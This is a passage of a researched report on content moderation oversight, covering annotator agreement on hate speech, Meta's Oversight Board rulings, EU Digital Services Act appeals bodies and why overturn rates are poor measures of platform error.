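- For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators sorted tweets from several countries into hateful, offensive and neutral, and also marked scams and adult content.
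- For *Explain the Flag* (2026), they judged whether texts in English, French and Greek contained hate speech.
- For *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), separate teams labelled English, Urdu and Spanish tweets with detailed guidelines and cultural training.
- For *AnimalFarm* (2026), they looked for hate in AI-generated pictures of humanlike characters.
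- Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that some members of the insulted groups have reclaimed as words of friendship or pride.

| Study | What annotators judged | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|
| *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* | Hate speech, three languages | 0.82 |
| *Explain the Flag* | Hate speech in French | 0.74 |
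| *Explain the Flag* | Hate speech in Greek | 0.65 |
| *Explain the Flag* | Hate speech in English | 0.54 |
| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | Adult content | 0.71 |
| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | Hateful, offensive or neutral | 0.50 |
| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | Scams | 0.25 |
| *AnimalFarm* | Hateful images | 0.56 |
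| Chance and colleagues | Reclaimed slurs | 0.06 to 0.21 |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different posts, questions and statistics. Still, people evidently agree more about adult content than about hate speech, perhaps because they can usually see nudity but have to infer hatred. Agreement was even lower for scams than for hate speech, so low agreement is not limited to questions about bigotry.

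In *AnimalFarm*, the first two annotators agreed on 96% of the images, but alpha was only 0.56 because one of the two labels was much more common. They rarely disagreed when a picture contained an explicit prop, such as a noose, the kind of visible detail Facebook's rules relied on.

The kappa of 0.82 shows that trained people can apply a definition of hate speech quite consistently, though they may still disagree about what is hateful. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, a researcher named Gordon warned that more precise definitions may simply lead annotators to suppress their real views.

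Chance and colleagues gave their annotators no training, and agreement was close to random. Each of the 21 annotators belonged to a group that a slur targets (Black people, LGBTQIA+ people or women) and judged 100 texts containing that slur. On whether to report a text as hate speech, their agreement was 0.18 when they assumed its author belonged to the group and 0.15 when they assumed the author did not. The exact figures deserve little weight, because there were so few annotators and all were recruited through networks for people who work in AI. But the study does undermine the popular idea that a platform can get reliable gold labels by asking members of the targeted group. They may understand the word better than outsiders do and still disagree with each other about a particular post.

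Facebook wrote a rule for one such case. In Phoenix, a post that called someone "my favorite" followed by the slur for Black people stayed up as "explicitly positive content". Reviewers could apply that rule consistently, but some people in this study would presumably object to the result.

Many disagreements are about how bad a post is. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) re-examined HateXplain, a widely used collection of labelled posts, and found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. Among the 950 disputed posts in a separate test set, 405 had received only the labels "hate speech" and "offensive", so no annotator had considered them harmless. A platform that removes hate speech but allows merely offensive remarks would delete or keep each of these posts depending on which annotator reviewed it.

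### Language models take over some of the work

When the pandemic began in March 2020, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent their reviewers home and relied more on software. They admitted that the software would remove too much. Meta now expects large language models to do better. It reported in December 2025 that in one test these models detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than both its existing software and its human reviewers. Meta plans to move to these models over the next few years and keep people for the most sensitive and difficult decisions, but it hasn't said how many reviewers will lose their jobs.

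Impersonation is a favourable test for a model because an account either belongs to the celebrity or doesn't, so success at it is weak evidence that the model can tell a reclaimed slur from a hateful one. Chance and colleagues found that scores from Perspective API, an older tool for detecting toxic language, matched their annotators' judgments poorly. A newer language model might do better, but the annotators agreed so little with one another that it isn't clear whose judgments it should match.

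Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But it had said in March that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. Some of the fall may therefore come from a change in how the samples were labelled.

If the model that removes posts is similar to the model that labels the samples, the two will probably miss many of the same things, and a nude picture that both miss will not count towards prevalence. Miguel's complaint about the heroin sale described the same problem with two employees instead of two models. Meta could test for it by having people label part of each sample without seeing the model's answer, and publishing how often they disagree with the model.

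## The Oversight Board and its rulings, 2018 to 2026

Meta calculates its accuracy and precision figures against its own rulebook, so a reviewer who faithfully applies a bad rule is scored as correct. In 2018 Facebook announced that it would create an outside body with the power to overrule it. The company badly needed to regain public trust. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained personal details from millions of accounts without consent, and Facebook had failed to deal with hate speech during the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its own first five years, people inside Facebook also accepted that executives should not make such important decisions about speech alone. An outside body would also take some of the blame for unpopular decisions, which may have been part of its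 appeal to Facebook.

The Board chose its first cases in October 2020 and began issuing rulings in January 2021. It hoped that other platforms would join or copy it, but none has. It now also wants to work on AI chatbots.

### Who decides, and what binds Meta

Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot respond to a ruling it dislikes by taking back money it has already committed. The Board's 21 members serve fixed terms and include academics, journalists and campaigners from around the world.

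A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to restore a post or to remove someone else's. Meta can also refer cases. The Board cannot hear every appeal, so it gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026). A panel of five members prepares each decision, and a majority of the whole Board must approve it.

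The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* distinguishes three kinds of ruling. A standard decision is a full review with recommendations. A summary decision covers a post on which Meta reversed its own decision after the Board selected the case. In urgent situations, the Board can issue an expedited decision within 30 days. All three bind Meta only on whether the particular post stays up, though Meta must also consider whether it can treat identical posts in a similar context the same way. Meta does not have to follow the Board's recommendations about rules and procedures, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days. Meta can also ask for a policy advisory opinion on a general subject, and it does not have to follow the advice.

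In each standard case, the Board asks whether Meta's decision was consistent with its published rules, with its stated values and with human-rights law. The values include safety, dignity and "voice", meaning freedom of expression, which Meta describes as paramount. The human-rights test comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds governments. Meta is not a party to it, but in 2021 the company promised to respect human rights in line with United Nations principles for businesses. A restriction on speech has to pass three parts:

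1. **Legality.** The rule must be public, and clear enough for users to follow it and for reviewers to apply it without unlimited discretion.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The rule must protect something that justifies limiting speech, such as other people's lives.
3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction must be the least intrusive one that would work, and it must not be excessive for what it protects.

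These are standards rather than rules, and the last one especially gives a panel wide discretion. Facebook's reviewers could not apply them in the few seconds they have for each post.

### The "death to Khamenei" case

In July 2022 a user posted a cartoon in a Facebook group that supported freedom for Iran. The cartoon showed the beard of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the country's Supreme Leader, turning into a fist around a chained and blindfolded woman. The caption said "marg bar" Khamenei. The phrase literally means "death to", but Iranian protesters also use it to mean "down with". Another user reported the post as hate speech, and a reviewer removed it as a threat.

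The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) reports that Meta then barred the post's author from posting anything for seven days and from posting in groups for 30, but told them only about the first penalty. The author appealed, and Meta's software closed the appeal without anyone reading it. After the Board picked the case, Meta still maintained that the post broke its rules, but restored it as newsworthy. By then both penalties had expired, and the government's National Day of Hijab and Chastity, around which critics were organising protests, had passed.

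The Board found that the post had not broken Meta's published ban on threats that could lead to death. The reviewer had relied on confidential guidance, under which Meta generally allowed "death to" statements as exaggeration but told reviewers to remove them if the target was in a "high-risk" category, such as heads of state. Like Facebook's older rule on threats, this guidance reduced a judgment to things a reviewer could check, in this case a phrase and a target. Neither the rest of the post nor what Iranians mean by the phrase affected the decision.

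The values test gave the same result. Removing the post denied the author their voice and did not improve safety, since Meta itself had concluded that the risk of violence was low.

Under human-rights law, Meta failed the legality test because its guidance was hidden from users. It passed the legitimate aim test, since protecting people from violence is a good reason to restrict speech. It failed the necessity and proportionality test because the removal didn't protect Khamenei from any real threat and the penalties shut the author out of political debate at an important moment.

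The Board accepted that "death to" can be harmful in some contexts. It contrasted Khamenei with the novelist Salman Rushdie, who was the subject of a religious decree and had recently survived an attempt on his life. It also thought Meta would have to remove such statements quickly during an event like the 6 January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, because politicians were in danger and English speakers rarely use the phrase as a slogan.

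The Board accepted that the reviewer had followed instructions and said the case was not an "enforcement error" but a fault in the guidance.

Meta made a serious argument that it needs "bright-line" rules to deal with threats at scale. The Board wanted reviewers to consider how people had used the phrase before, what the rest of the post said and whether protests were under way. Many reviewers would get that wrong, or at least disagree about it. But the Board also proposed that, in the meantime, Meta simply tell reviewers that "marg bar Khamenei" does not break the rules in the context of protests in Iran. A reviewer could apply that instruction in seconds, although five people had spent months on the contextual judgment behind it.

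### Whether a ruling reaches similar posts

Meta restored the cartoon under a "narrow" allowance, which covers a single post and does not extend to identical ones. It could have issued a "scaled" allowance for the slogan, as it had during three earlier periods of unrest or elections in Iran. Allowances of either kind were rare. Meta issued 68 worldwide in the year to June 2022.

On 23 January 2023, two weeks after the Board published its ruling, Meta began in response to allow the slogan in the context of the protests. It also searched for earlier removals and reversed penalties, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader* (2023). The Board had asked how many posts Meta restored and how many accounts this affected, but Meta replied that it was still working out which figures it could share.

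The Board therefore measured the effect from outside by counting posts with the slogan before and after the change. Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* (2025) reports that the Board found about 30% more of these posts on Instagram and no statistically significant difference in Facebook groups and pages, so the ruling had no detectable effect where the case had started. The Instagram increase may not be due to the rule change, because the protests also grew and shrank for other reasons, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two influences.

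A later opinion, on the Arabic word "shaheed" (loosely translated as "martyr"), affected more speech. Meta said it had removed more content for this word than for any other single word, because Meta treated it as praise whenever it referred to someone the company had designated as dangerous. The Board said the word has several meanings and asked for a narrower rule. After Meta adopted most of the advice, the number of daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

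Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have found to break its rules, and its software automatically removes each new exact copy. In 2022 the Board considered a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a reviewer had wrongly added to a bank. Because of that one mistake, the software also removed other people's posts of the cartoon. Taking an image out of the bank stops the automatic removal of all its copies.

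The Board's rulings are harder to apply to posts that are similar but not identical. In its first year of rulings, the Board criticised Meta's software for removing pictures that raised awareness of breast cancer, and it later had to return to the subject. In 2026 it published a summary decision on five posts in which people used slurs positively or about themselves. Facebook's reviewers in Phoenix already had an exception for positive uses of one slur in 2019, but Meta was evidently still removing such posts by mistake.

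### What reasons add to a label

The reviewer's label on the cartoon recorded only that it broke the rule on violence. An Iranian user could learn from the ruling that heads of state had special protection, that the reviewer was not free to consider context, and what sort of post should stay up in future. A critic can dispute a particular step in the ruling's reasoning, such as by arguing that reviewers cannot reliably tell a protest slogan from a threat.

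Written reasons also allow the Board to use past rulings as precedent. It supported its reading of "marg bar" with two earlier cases. In one, an Indigenous artist's post contained "kill the Indian" but condemned violence. In the other, a Russian poem used "kill a fascist" to draw attention to a cycle of violence. Both rulings had established that Meta should read a violent phrase in the context of the whole post. The Board therefore gives more weight to past rulings than the American film board gives to past ratings. A certifier could test how consistent precedent makes the Board by giving the same case to two panels and comparing their reasons as well as their verdicts.

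The Board's charter also allows a ruling to include dissenting views. From a dissent, readers can learn where reasonable people differ, and Meta can learn that a similar case might be decided differently. The Iran ruling contains no dissent, but an outsider cannot tell whether it was unanimous, because it doesn't give the vote and the Board notes that a ruling may not represent the views of every member.

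The Board's reviews take time and money. In the cartoon case, the Board asked Meta 29 questions, received 162 public comments, and hired researchers and linguists. Almost six months passed between the post and the ruling.

### Appeals, rulings and reversals

The Board decides a tiny fraction of the cases that users bring to it.

| Period | Appeals | Published decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | More than 1 million | 12 |
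| July to September 2022 alone | 270,843 | 2 |
| 2024 | 558,235 | 65 |

The 2022 figures come from Gizmodo (2023), except those for the single quarter, which come from the Oversight Board. In 2024 the Board issued one decision for roughly every 8,600 appeals. A third of that year's appeals came from the United States and Canada, but only 7% came from Central and South Asia and 3% from sub-Saharan Africa. If the Board chose cases at random, most would therefore come from North America and Europe.

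In 2022 the Board overturned Meta in nine of its 12 published decisions (75%). It had picked those cases because they were important or difficult, so the figure is not an estimate of how often Meta is wrong. In another 32 cases that the Board was considering that year, Meta concluded that its original decision had been incorrect. These reversals are in some ways more worrying than the nine overturned decisions, because Meta recognized the errors just by looking at the posts again, without the Board having to persuade it.

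The Board issues summary decisions in such cases. It counted 31 of them among its 65 decisions in 2024, while Meta counted 19. Neither explains the difference, which may come from how each counts a decision that covers several posts.

Users can ask the Board to restore a post that was removed or to remove one that was left up, whereas American film distributors can appeal only for a milder rating. In 2022, 92% of appeals asked the Board to restore something. A person whose post was removed has a stronger reason to complain than a stranger who saw a post that should have come down.

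### Two counts of the same recommendations

The Board writes in its five-year review that Meta "has implemented 75%" of its more than 300 recommendations. Meta's figure, given in *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025), is higher, at 80% of 292. Neither percentage measures how often Meta did what the Board asked.

The Board's annual report gives a more detailed count, as of August 2025:

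| Status of the recommendation | Number |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta partly carried it out | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published evidence | 47 |
| Meta declined | 46 |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 |

The Oversight Board reports 317 recommendations and counts 74% as implemented, in progress or work Meta says it already does. (The first four rows of the table come to 77%, and all six add up to 315.) Published evidence shows that Meta has implemented 107 (34%) at least partly, including 60 (19%) fully. The claim that Meta has "implemented" 75% therefore depends on counting unfinished work and accepting Meta's word.

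Meta's 80% is looser still, because it includes every recommendation that the company has committed to implementing or is "assessing the feasibility" of implementing. In reply to the seven recommendations in the Iran ruling, Meta said it would implement two fully and three in part, and assess the feasibility of the other two. All seven count under its measure, even though one of the two under assessment was to publish the criteria by which software closes appeals, and Meta said in the same reply that it had no current plans to do so.

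Even "complete" can mean that Meta has stopped working on a recommendation. The Board asked for a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could do their work with Meta's new data tool. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta listed the recommendation as implemented "in part" and "complete". It cited continuing contact with users and a public log of changes, but no survey. The Board had stated in advance what would count as success, much as a certifier would, but Meta closed the recommendation on other evidence.

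### Too small, and too close to Meta

Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a campaign group in Brussels, told Dawn in December 2025 that moderation on Meta's platforms had got worse since the Board began. He argued that effective oversight would have to be much bigger and faster, and have the power to change how the platforms work. The Board's best reply is that it picks cases for the general problems they expose, and its opinion on "shaheed" changed how Meta treated many thousands of posts. But that change came through a recommendation, which Meta could have refused. The Board's binding power covers one post at a time, so Penfrat is right that it can't order the changes that would matter most.

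Meta also controls the Board's income. In July 2022 it committed $150 million over three years (Meta, 2022), and in 2024 it added $30 million to fund the Board through 2027. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts the latest contribution at $13 million. The trust prevents Meta from punishing a particular ruling by withdrawing money, but not from offering less next time. The Board has continued to criticise Meta in public, which suggests the safeguards work to some extent. Even so, the Board would probably not qualify as a third party in the strict sense certifiers use, for much the same reason as the American film board.

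The Board's dependence on Meta for information may be a bigger problem. In the Iran case, Meta fully answered 26 of the Board's 29 questions and partially answered the other three, including one about how accurately it enforced the rule on threats in Farsi. In a case about American posts on abortion, the Board asked Meta to publish regular accuracy data for the same rule, and Meta hasn't done so. Without such figures, the Board can establish that a removal was wrong but not how common such errors are.

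### Community Notes and the January 2025 changes

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta replaced it with Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts. This was probably a bigger change than any the Board had recommended. The Board could only comment afterwards, and in April it said that Meta had acted "hastily".

The Board also recommended that Meta keep comparing Community Notes with professional fact-checking on speed, accuracy and volume, especially where false information could endanger the public. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible.

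Meta then asked the Board for an opinion on expanding Community Notes outside the United States, and the Board accepted the request on 19 November 2025. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, expected the opinion to set out which factors Meta should consider in other countries and how to weigh them. That is a useful role, but Meta had already decided on its own to replace its previous system with Community Notes in the United States.

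### Prominent accounts

Under a programme called cross-check, Meta gives posts from influential accounts, and posts that are spreading fast, an extra review before removing them. The Board investigated the programme after a whistleblower revealed it. It found that rule-breaking posts by well-known people stayed up for days, and in some cases weeks or months, while they waited for review. The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta later reported that between late 2022 and early 2023 it had cut the time to a decision by 96% for 90% of the tasks in the review queues.

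From May 2022, Meta's internal teams removed "marg bar Khamenei" without penalising the author, but outsourced reviewers could not make that exception. A famous user whose post went to the internal team through cross-check could therefore avoid the penalties that silenced an ordinary user, the author of the cartoon in the Iran case.

In October 2026 the Board complained that Meta had left the Instagram account of No Kings, a movement protesting against President Trump, out of its cross-check programme. Meta's software had deactivated the account on a weekend of nationwide demonstrations. Meta apologised and blamed an automated response to unusual activity. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) reports the Board's view that cross-check would probably have prevented the mistake. The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring'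 failures in election content moderation* (2026) reports that the Board saw a pattern of failures around the American midterms and Brazil's presidential election.

The two complaints are compatible. A second review prevents mistakes, so it matters who gets one. A protest movement has a good claim to one during the week of its protests, but so does the Iranian user, who would not have been on any list of important accounts.

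### Banned accounts

Until 2026 the Oversight Board's appeals system dealt with posts, although losing an account harms a user far more than losing a post. That year the Board began a pilot to review Meta's decisions to disable accounts. The pilot's first ruling concerned an account that Meta had permanently disabled for severe threats against a journalist. In its summary, the Board raised "due process concerns" about how Meta bans people. Bell (2026) covered the decision for the technology site Engadget in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*.

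On 2 December 2026 the Board announced a second case, which Meta had referred. An Instagram account had a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders from the Second World War period. It had posted nothing else. Meta said it would have removed the picture if a user had shared it as an ordinary post, but it disabled the whole account because using the picture as a profile picture signalled the account's purpose. The reviewer had to infer the user's purpose from a name, a photograph and two lightning-bolt emojis. The Board has asked the public how much context and discretion such a decision should involve.

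## Appeals required by European law, 2022 to 2026

Meta created the Oversight Board voluntarily, but the European Union requires appeals by law. Its Digital Services Act, passed in October 2022 and applied in full since February 2024, gives users of all but the smallest platforms the right to contest moderation decisions, first with the platform and then with an outside body.

### The path of a contested decision

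If Instagram removes a photograph, the Digital Services Act (text published by the Council of the EU) requires it to send the photographer a statement of reasons. The statement must name the law or rule the photograph broke, explain why, and disclose any use of software in the decision. Platforms must give the same explanation when they demote a post, stop it from earning money or suspend an account, but not when they remove bulk spam.

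The photographer then has at least six months to file an internal complaint, free of charge. Instagram must have qualified staff supervise its answer and can't leave it entirely to software. People who report a post as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

The photographer can next take her dispute to an out-of-court settlement body, which she chooses from a list of certified bodies. This costs her little or nothing, and the platform pays all the body's fees if she wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case. She can also go to court at any stage. The final version of the Act requires both sides only to engage with the body in good faith. The European Commission's first draft would have bound platforms to the outcome, but lawmakers dropped this.

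A Czech photographer appealed to Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, in December 2025 after Facebook removed an artistic nude. According to its *Transparency Report*, the Centre found that the photographer had blurred the nipples as Meta's rules required, and it recommended restoring the picture for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

### What the certificate covers

A national regulator certifies each out-of-court dispute settlement body for up to five years and can revoke the certificate. The body must show that it is independent of platforms and users, has expertise in the disputes it takes, pays its members the same whoever wins, and works quickly under fair, published procedures. Ireland's media regulator certified Appeals Centre Europe from 26 September 2024 to 26 September 2029, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*.

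The certificate covers the body and its procedures, not whether its decisions are correct. It resembles accreditation, except that the Act doesn't require consistent decisions. A body must report each year on how many disputes it received, how they ended, how long they took and any problems it had, but it doesn't have to let anyone re-decide a sample of its cases.

*DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), from the technology industry lobby CCIA Europe, warned that the Act doesn't define the "necessary" expertise, so bodies that know less than others may decide inconsistently. The warning is fair, even though platforms have an obvious interest in weak appeals.

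The fees are another weakness. A body can't tie its members' pay to the outcome of a dispute, but its income depends on how many disputes it handles, and users choose which body hears them. A body with a reputation for siding with users should therefore attract more disputes.

### Fifty million reversals

In the Act's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports these totals as a success for users. The Commission adds that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law. The Act therefore mostly gives people a right to have a company's own rules applied properly.

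Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed their decisions, wholly or in part, in response to 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. This rate differed greatly between services.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
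| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |

Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes, so the average excludes them. Very few users take a dispute to an out-of-court body; Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the same six months. Certified bodies decided 7,770 disputes, and 85.5% of those decisions went against the platform.

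### What Appeals Centre Europe found

The Appeals Centre's figures suggest that default decisions explain much of that 85.5%. The Centre can find for the user by default, without seeing the disputed content, if the platform doesn't supply it within 30 days. Between April 2025 and March 2026, 7,378 of the Centre's more than 10,200 decisions (72%) were defaults. Counting defaults, 88% of its decisions went against the platform. A default shows that the platform failed to supply the content, which is a real failing, but it is no evidence of whether the platform's original decision was right.

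Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram suspensions, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content. YouTube sent the Centre nothing in 2025. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reported YouTube's objection that the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement.

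In the other 2,907 cases, the Centre looked at the content and checked whether the platform's decision followed its own rules, taking human rights into account.

| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Post left up | About 2,160 | 63% |
| Post removed | About 590 | 52% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

Nearly half of the reviewed cases (1,433) concerned posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech. The Centre overturned 70% of those decisions, compared with 48% in the remaining cases.

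Campaign groups brought many of these cases. Three organisations that monitor hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, and the Centre sided with them 68% of the time. Another group submitted hundreds of disputes over racist Instagram comments around a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many of the comments compared Black players to monkeys. The Centre had reviewed 20 of these disputes when it reported, and it overturned Meta's decision in all of them. These were serious failures to enforce a clear rule, but groups like these search for posts that break the rules, so their success rate mostly measures how well they search.

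The results also vary widely by subject. The Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals under rules on restricted goods, but none of the 19 decisions to leave such posts up, which suggests that platforms enforce those rules too strictly. On misinformation, it agreed with 69% of decisions to leave a post up.

### Other bodies, and whether platforms obey

The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine certified bodies. User Rights, in Berlin, has published some of the most detailed results. Eder, Russo and colleagues discuss these results in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so all of them have an interest in the system's growth.

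User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, and in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. As in Dublin, missing information raised the overall rate. In disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the post, User Rights decided 66% because information was missing, nearly always for the user.

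Platforms can ignore any of these decisions. User Rights found that TikTok ended up treating the content as User Rights had recommended nearly 90% of the time, and Meta's platforms about 13% of the time. These figures overstate compliance because they include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta.

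Appeals Centre Europe has less information, but it suggests the same conclusion. Of its more than 1,000 decisions in the three campaign groups' cases, it knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. The Commission writes that out-of-court bodies overturned platforms in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, "restoring content and accounts", but in many cases the bodies only recommended that platforms restore them.

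Regulators can punish a platform for running a poor appeals system. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), a law firm's note on the Commission's preliminary findings, warns of fines of up to 6% of global revenue. Such fines give platforms a strong reason to offer a working complaint form, but platforms can still reject a particular verdict.

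### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the share of complaints that platforms reverse "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". A simple calculation shows why a reversal rate of 30% or 40% doesn't mean that platforms get that share of their decisions wrong.

Suppose a platform makes 1,000,000 decisions and gets 95% of them right. One in ten of the people it wronged appeals. One in 200 of the others also appeals, perhaps out of anger or because appealing is free. Suppose also that the appeals body never makes a mistake.

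| Original decision | Number | Appeals | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Right | 950,000 | 4,750 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 9,750 | 5,000 |

The body overturns 5,000 of 9,750 appeals, or 51%, although the platform was wrong only 5% of the time. In general, if *e* is the error rate, *w* the share of wronged people who appeal and *r* the share of everyone else who appeals:

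Overturn rate = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*)

An outsider who knows only the overturn rate can't solve this for *e*. Even if the platform made the same decisions, the overturn rate would fall to 10% if one in 20 of the others appealed instead of one in 200, and rise to 84% if only one in 1,000 did.

This may explain part of the gap between YouTube's 9.6% and SHEIN's 93.5%. In the same six months, YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", so it evidently receives many hopeless appeals. Those would lower its reversal rate regardless of how accurate its first decisions were. A shop whose product SHEIN has delisted probably complains only when it expects to win.

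The overturn rate is also a poor measure of the appeals body's accuracy. A body that decided those 9,750 appeals by coin toss would overturn about 50% of them, compared with 51% for the perfect body, but it would leave half of the wronged appellants without a remedy and reverse about 2,375 correct decisions.

Reversals can still establish a minimum error rate. If each one corrects a real mistake, the platform in the example made at least 5,000 mistakes, an error rate of at least 0.5%. If it had reported a rate of 0.3%, the reversals would show that the figure was too low. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) develops this idea by borrowing from financial auditors, who treat a misstatement they have found differently from one they project from a sample. The true rate can be much higher than the minimum, and in this example it is ten times as high.

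Calculating even a minimum requires a count of all the decisions, and the public data on that count are poor. Platforms file their statements of reasons in an EU database. According to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), Pinterest filed 169 million for 85 million monthly users, while X filed 0.22 million for 65 million. Differences in moderation alone seem unlikely to explain a gap that large. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found that platforms still use vague categories, leave optional fields empty and submit inconsistent data.

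The proper way to estimate an error rate is to draw decisions at random and judge them again. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) uses this method to estimate precision and recall (the share of all violating posts that a platform catches). A random sample of 1,000 decisions from the platform in the example would contain about 50 errors and put the rate between roughly 3.6% and 6.4%. The Act requires platforms to report indicators of accuracy only for their automated tools. It also requires yearly outside audits of the largest platforms.

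### Correcting an error or disagreeing with it

Both the minimum and the random sample depend on the second verdict being right. That seems safe for the blurred photograph, because anyone can check the picture against the rule. Hate speech is harder to judge, and in several of the labelling studies described earlier, agreement between annotators was only moderate after correcting for chance. If half of all trained reviewers would remove a borderline comment, a second reviewer will reverse the first decision half the time, whichever way it went, even though neither reviewer has misread the rule. People probably appeal more often over posts like this than over obvious ones, so some unknown part of every overturn rate reflects disagreement between reviewers rather than error.

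Platforms' own concessions are better evidence of error. Before ruling, User Rights shows the platform the user's explanation, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform conceded at that point. But one platform conceded in more than half of its cases and another in about 2%. Some platforms may concede because it is easier than arguing, and others may refuse without reviewing the case carefully.

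A certified body could test, with fairly little work, whether its overturned decisions reflect platform mistakes or differences between its own reviewers. It could give 200 closed cases, with the verdicts removed, to a different panel of its own staff. If the second panel reached the same result in 190, the overturned decisions were probably mistakes under the body's reading of the rules. If it agreed in only 120, many results depended on which panel reviewed the case. None of the bodies' published results includes such a test.

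Different bodies may also decide similar cases differently because they apply different rules. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't rule on whether content is illegal. User Rights applies European law and fundamental rights as well as the platform's terms, according to Open Terms Archive's *User Rights*. Suppose a comment on Instagram is a criminal insult in Germany but breaks none of Meta's rules. User Rights could recommend removing it, while the Appeals Centre would have to uphold Meta's decision to leave it up. Both decisions would be correct under the bodies' own rules, and the person insulted can choose either body, though she may not know that they differ. User Rights' 72% and the Appeals Centre's 59% don't show which is harder on platforms, because the two bodies apply different rules and heard different disputes.

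No study appears to have given the same cases to two certified bodies. The closest is a test by HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Its lawyers selected posts that were very probably illegal, and a second lawyer checked each choice. HateAid reported 301 posts, made 134 internal complaints and brought 50 proceedings before four certified bodies. The test was useful for checking whether the procedures work for victims, but 50 proceedings are too few to compare the four bodies' judgment.

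Ordinary cases won't supply the comparison either, because a platform may refuse to take part in a dispute that another body has already resolved on the same grounds. Someone would have to set up a test that gives each body the same posts and files. Two bodies that each overturn 59% of decisions would agree by chance only about 52% of the time, so high raw agreement would be evidence of consistent judgment, unlike in samples where harm is rare and chance agreement is high.

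## Audits and standards that certify the process, 2020 to 2026

An auditor can check how a platform makes and counts its moderation decisions without ruling, as an appeals body must, on whether a post should stay up. Several such audits and certificates have appeared since 2020, some voluntary and some required by law.

### EY's audit of Meta's figures

In August 2020 Facebook invited outside auditors to examine the figures in its quarterly enforcement report. Sarang (2020) wrote in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*, "No company should grade its own homework." The academics who had reviewed the same figures a year earlier could judge only the design of Facebook's methods. In May 2021 Facebook chose EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, and this time gave the reviewers data and evidence as well as explanations.

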